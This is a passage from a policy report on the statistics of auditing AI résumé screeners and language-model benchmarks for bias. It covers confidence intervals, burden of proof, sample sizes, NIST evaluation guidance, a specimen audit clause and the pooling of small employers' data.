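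√(1/86 − 1/200 + 1/100 − 1/200) = 0.108

The 90 percent interval is 0.86 × e^(±1.645 × 0.108), or about 0.72 to 1.03. It leaves 5 percent on each side, so each end is a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound.

Whether the tool passes depends on who has the burden of proof. It passes if the regulator must prove that the true ratio is below 0.8, because the interval extends up to 1.03, but it fails if the company must prove that the ratio is above 0.8, because the interval extends down to 0.72. Among the rules described earlier, Colorado's draft for insurers comes closest to assigning this burden. It counts a difference only if it is statistically significant, which in effect puts the burden on the regulator.

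The burden of proof works like a guard band. If each group has 200 people and half of the men advance, a company with the burden of proof would need a measured ratio of about 0.95 to pass, while a regulator with the burden would need a measured ratio of about 0.65 or lower to prove a violation. The table shows the approximate chance that a tool passes under each rule.

| True ratio | Measured ratio must reach 0.8 | Company must prove it is above 0.8 | Regulator must prove it is below 0.8 |
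|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1% | Under 1% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 13% | Under 1% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 30% | Over 99% |
| 1.0 | 99% | 72% | Over 99% |

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the company is that it holds the records and can collect more. If the regulator has the burden, a company benefits from having little data, because a wide interval makes a violation harder to prove. The main argument for putting the burden on the regulator is that a penalty should require evidence of a violation. With this sample, a company that had the burden would fail 28 percent of the time even if its tool treated men and women identically.

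Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different consequences. A company should have to prove that its tool meets the limit before advertising it as having passed, and a regulator should have to prove that the tool does not meet the limit before imposing a fine. A rule with three possible results can satisfy both requirements. The tool passes if the whole interval is above 0.8, fails if the whole interval is below 0.8, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result, as the tool in this example would. ILAC describes a similar rule for laboratories that splits the uncertain cases into "conditional pass" and "conditional fail".

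### How many applicants a verdict needs

Audits of small groups will usually be inconclusive under this rule, so a regulator needs to know how much data a clear verdict takes. Let *p* be the selection rate for men, *q* the selection rate for women and *R* the true ratio *q*/*p*. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [(1 − p)/p + (1 − q)/q] ÷ [ln(R / 0.8)]²

The figure 1.645 gives 95 percent confidence that a passing tool has a ratio above 0.8. The figure 0.842 gives 80 percent power, so a tool with the true ratio *R* will pass 80 percent of audits.

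Suppose the true ratio is 0.9 and half of the men advance, so that *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.45. The first term is 2.487², or 6.18. The second is 1 + 1.222, or 2.222. The logarithm of 0.9/0.8 is 0.1178, and its square is 0.01387. The result is

n = 6.18 × 2.222 ÷ 0.01387 ≈ 990

The audit therefore needs about 990 men and 990 women. The number depends heavily on how close the tool is to the limit and how selective the employer is.

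| True ratio | People per group if 50% of men advance | People per group if 10% of men advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3,960 | 33,200 |
| 0.90 | 990 | 8,500 |
| 0.95 | 440 | 3,900 |
| 1.00 | 250 | 2,200 |

Selective employers need far more applicants because the precision of the ratio depends mostly on how many people the tool advances. A regulator could publish a fixed pass mark so that companies don't have to do the statistics themselves. With 990 people in each group and half of the men advancing, a measured ratio of about 0.87 would show that the true ratio is above 0.8. According to ILAC, anti-doping authorities use a fixed margin of this kind, called a guard band, for every laboratory. For hiring tools, the regulator would need a table of pass marks for different selection rates and group sizes.

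### Official guidance on uncertainty in AI evaluation

In early 2026, the US standards institute NIST published two voluntary guidance documents on evaluation statistics for benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first, a draft called NIST AI 800-2, on January 30 and invited comments until March 31. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to document what they want to measure, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

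The other document, NIST AI 800-3, is Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). It separates benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. NIST's announcement of the document, *New Report*, explains that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Audit mandates usually concern how a system behaves in general, so they should specify the wider interval.

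Repeated runs reduce only part of this uncertainty. Let *B* be the variance between questions, *W* the variance between repeated answers to the same question, *n* the number of questions and *m* the number of runs. Then

standard error = √(B/n + W/(n × m))

Suppose a model gives biased answers 10 percent of the time, with *B* at 0.05 and *W* at 0.04. Asking 200 questions once each gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Asking each question ten times lowers it to 1.6 points. Asking 400 different questions once each lowers it to 1.5 points and takes a fifth as many answers. In a NIST example of how much the two variances can differ, models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered the same table question more consistently than the same logic question, but their performance varied more from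 one table question to another.

Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. This model often gives narrower intervals than a simple average but requires more assumptions. The simple average still gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, and a company or a court can check it more easily, so it is probably the better default for a legal test.

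*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document recommends running each question several times, using a power calculation to set the number of questions, and keeping complete records of the model version, provider and settings. It also advises evaluators who adjust their prompts to do so on questions they don't use for the final result.

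The Network's guidance recommends varied questions but gives no formula for groups of related questions, such as ten on each political topic. Statisticians usually handle this with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where *k* is the number of questions in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within it. With ten questions per topic and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. A test with 1,000 questions is then only as precise as one with about 360 unrelated questions.

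When a language model grades the answers, the guidance calls for people to check a representative sample. It suggests several methods, including prediction-powered inference, which uses that sample to correct the result. Suppose an AI grader marks 5 percent of 1,000 answers as biased. People check a random 200 of them and find that the grader missed five biased answers and wrongly flagged one. The grader's rate is therefore about 2 percentage points too low, and the corrected rate is 7 percent. The corrected rate has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for the uncorrected rate, because the correction is based on only 200 human judgments. If the limit were 6.5 percent, the uncorrected result would look like a clear pass, but the corrected result would be inconclusive.

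The guidance has two gaps for anyone writing an audit mandate. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do and excludes "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most tests of bias and political neutrality are propensity tests. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, so it contains no decision rule. NIST's later drafts cover other subjects. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for designing customized assessments, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns studies of how much AI improves what people can do.

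### A specimen clause

The following clause shows how a law could fill these gaps for a yearly audit of a résumé screener. It covers only differences between men and women.

1. Construct: The audit measures the share of female applicants whom the tool advances, divided by the share of male applicants whom it advances. This ratio must be between 0.80 and 1.25.
2. Population: The auditor must include everyone the tool assessed during the year, and must report how many applicants were of unknown sex and how many of those advanced.
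3. Model version: Before the audit year begins, the company must file the model version, its instructions and the cutoff score. It must report every later change, and the auditor must analyze materially different versions separately.
4. Item count: Each group must be large enough for a tool with a true ratio of 0.90 to have an 80 percent chance of passing. A technical annex lists the numbers.
5. Runs: The auditor must use the decisions that applicants actually received. The auditor must also run 200 randomly chosen applications through the tool five more times and report how often the decision changes.
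6. Scorer check: If software interprets the tool's output, two people must independently check 200 randomly chosen outputs. The auditor must correct the ratio for the errors they find and widen the interval accordingly.
7. Uncertainty method: The auditor must calculate a 90 percent interval by the method in the annex, which must allow for related cases, such as applicants for the same opening.
8. Decision rule: The tool passes if the whole interval is between 0.80 and 1.25, and fails if the whole interval is below 0.80 or above 1.25. Any other result is inconclusive. A pass or a fail also becomes inconclusive if a different assumption about applicants of unknown sex could change it.
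9. Inconclusive result: The company must publish the result and may use the tool for another 12 months, but must not advertise it as having passed. If the next result is also inconclusive, the company must join a pooled audit or stop using the tool.
10. Retesting: The company may retest the same version at most twice, by adding new applicants to the earlier ones, and must report every result. If it wants this option, it must say so before the first test, and the auditor must then use 95 percent intervals throughout.
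11. Release of data: The company must publish the counts for each group and type of job, the intervals and the auditor's code. It must keep individual records for three years, for the regulator to inspect in confidence.

What happens after an inconclusive result largely determines who has the burden of proof. If an employer could keep using the tool indefinitely, it would have no reason to collect more data. If it had to stop at once, many employers would have to drop fair tools because they had too few applicants for a conclusive result. Laboratory standards don't settle this. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* includes sampling error in a test's uncertainty but gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. The clause's 12-month period is a compromise that will leave some unfair tools in use for another year.

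The clause limits retests because even honest retests increase the chance of a false pass. Suppose a tool's true ratio is exactly 0.80, and the auditor adds the same number of new applicants for each retest. With 90 percent intervals, the tool would pass at least one of three tests about 10 percent of the time, twice the intended rate. With 95 percent intervals, this falls to about 5 percent, but the company needs about 1,260 people per group instead of 990 to have the same chance of passing the first test.

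The clause is strict about missing data. For a tool with a measured ratio of 0.90 and 990 people in each group, the interval is about 0.83 to 0.97. About 40 applicants of unknown sex would make this result inconclusive, because they could all be women whom the tool rejected. A regulator could accept a milder assumption if the company contacted a sample of those applicants and learned their sex.

If an audit has not properly checked its scorer, it should report no result rather than an inconclusive one, because more data can resolve an inconclusive result but cannot correct a faulty scorer. Li and colleagues use a separate label, "scorer-unvalidated", and had to apply it to three of their own ten combinations of model and test.

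Extending the clause to race means comparing several groups with a reference group that the law has fixed in advance. If the tool has to pass every comparison, a tool that breaks the limit for any group still has at most a 5 percent chance of a false pass, because it has to pass that group's comparison. The risk of a false fail grows with the number of comparisons, so the annex should require stronger evidence for each fail. A fair tool is also less likely to pass all the comparisons, so the audit needs more applicants.

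In a contract that requires political neutrality, the construct and the population are the hardest items to specify. Once the agency defined neutrality, the clause would produce consistent decisions about whether the model met that definition, but people who disagreed with the definition would have no reason to accept those decisions.

### Small employers

The strongest practical objection to the clause is that small employers cannot supply the data. An employer whose tool assesses 40 men and 40 women a year would need about 25 years to reach 990 of each. Twenty-five such employers using the same tool could reach that number in one year by pooling their records.

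Simple pooling can create a false disparity, as in the earlier example of two employers with a pooled ratio of 0.30. The auditor can avoid this by comparing men and women within each employer before combining the results. If an employer advances *a* of *n* women and *b* of *m* men, and *N* is its total number of applicants, the Mantel-Haenszel method gives

combined ratio = Σ(a × m / N) ÷ Σ(b × n / N)

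The sums run over all employers. In that example, both sums are 45 + 9 = 54, so the combined ratio is 1, as it should be.

Pooling can still hide discrimination by a single employer. Suppose 24 of the 25 small employers each advance 20 of 40 men and 20 of 40 women, but the last one uses a setting that advances 20 of its 40 men and only 10 of its 40 women. The combined ratio is 0.98. The last employer's own ratio is 0.50, with a 90 percent interval of about 0.30 to 0.84, so this result would also be inconclusive on its own. The regulator should therefore receive each employer's counts and investigate unusual ones, for example by running identical applications through that employer's settings. This takes the regulator time and requires employers to share records they may prefer to keep private.

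### Methods that become outdated

A detailed method can also stop being useful over time. An audit based on the BBQ bias test, for example, would now reveal little because leading models answer nearly all of its questions neutrally. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators of the most capable models to check for this problem, known as saturation.

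A legislature can reduce the risk by splitting the rule between the law and a technical annex. The law would set out the construct to be measured, the legal limit, the burden of proof and the consequences of each result. The annex would contain the formulas, sample sizes and scorer checks, and the regulator would have to review it every two years. The annex's numbers should follow from error rates that the legislature has chosen, so that the regulator cannot quietly make the test easier by shrinking the sample.

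An annex gives power to the people who write it, and critics of the EU's standards committees object to this kind of transfer. Each revision also makes results harder to compare over time. To help with comparison, the regulator could require auditors to apply the old and new methods to the same records for one year, at extra cost to companies.

The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses a review. If the annex expires, companies may be required to test but have no method for doing so, which is why Colorado waived its testing requirement for insurers. If the annex stays in force, an old method can remain in use for decades, as the federal four-fifths rule has since 1978. Keeping the annex in force is the safer default, provided that companies can ask the regulator to approve a better method and must report results from both methods until the regulator decides.
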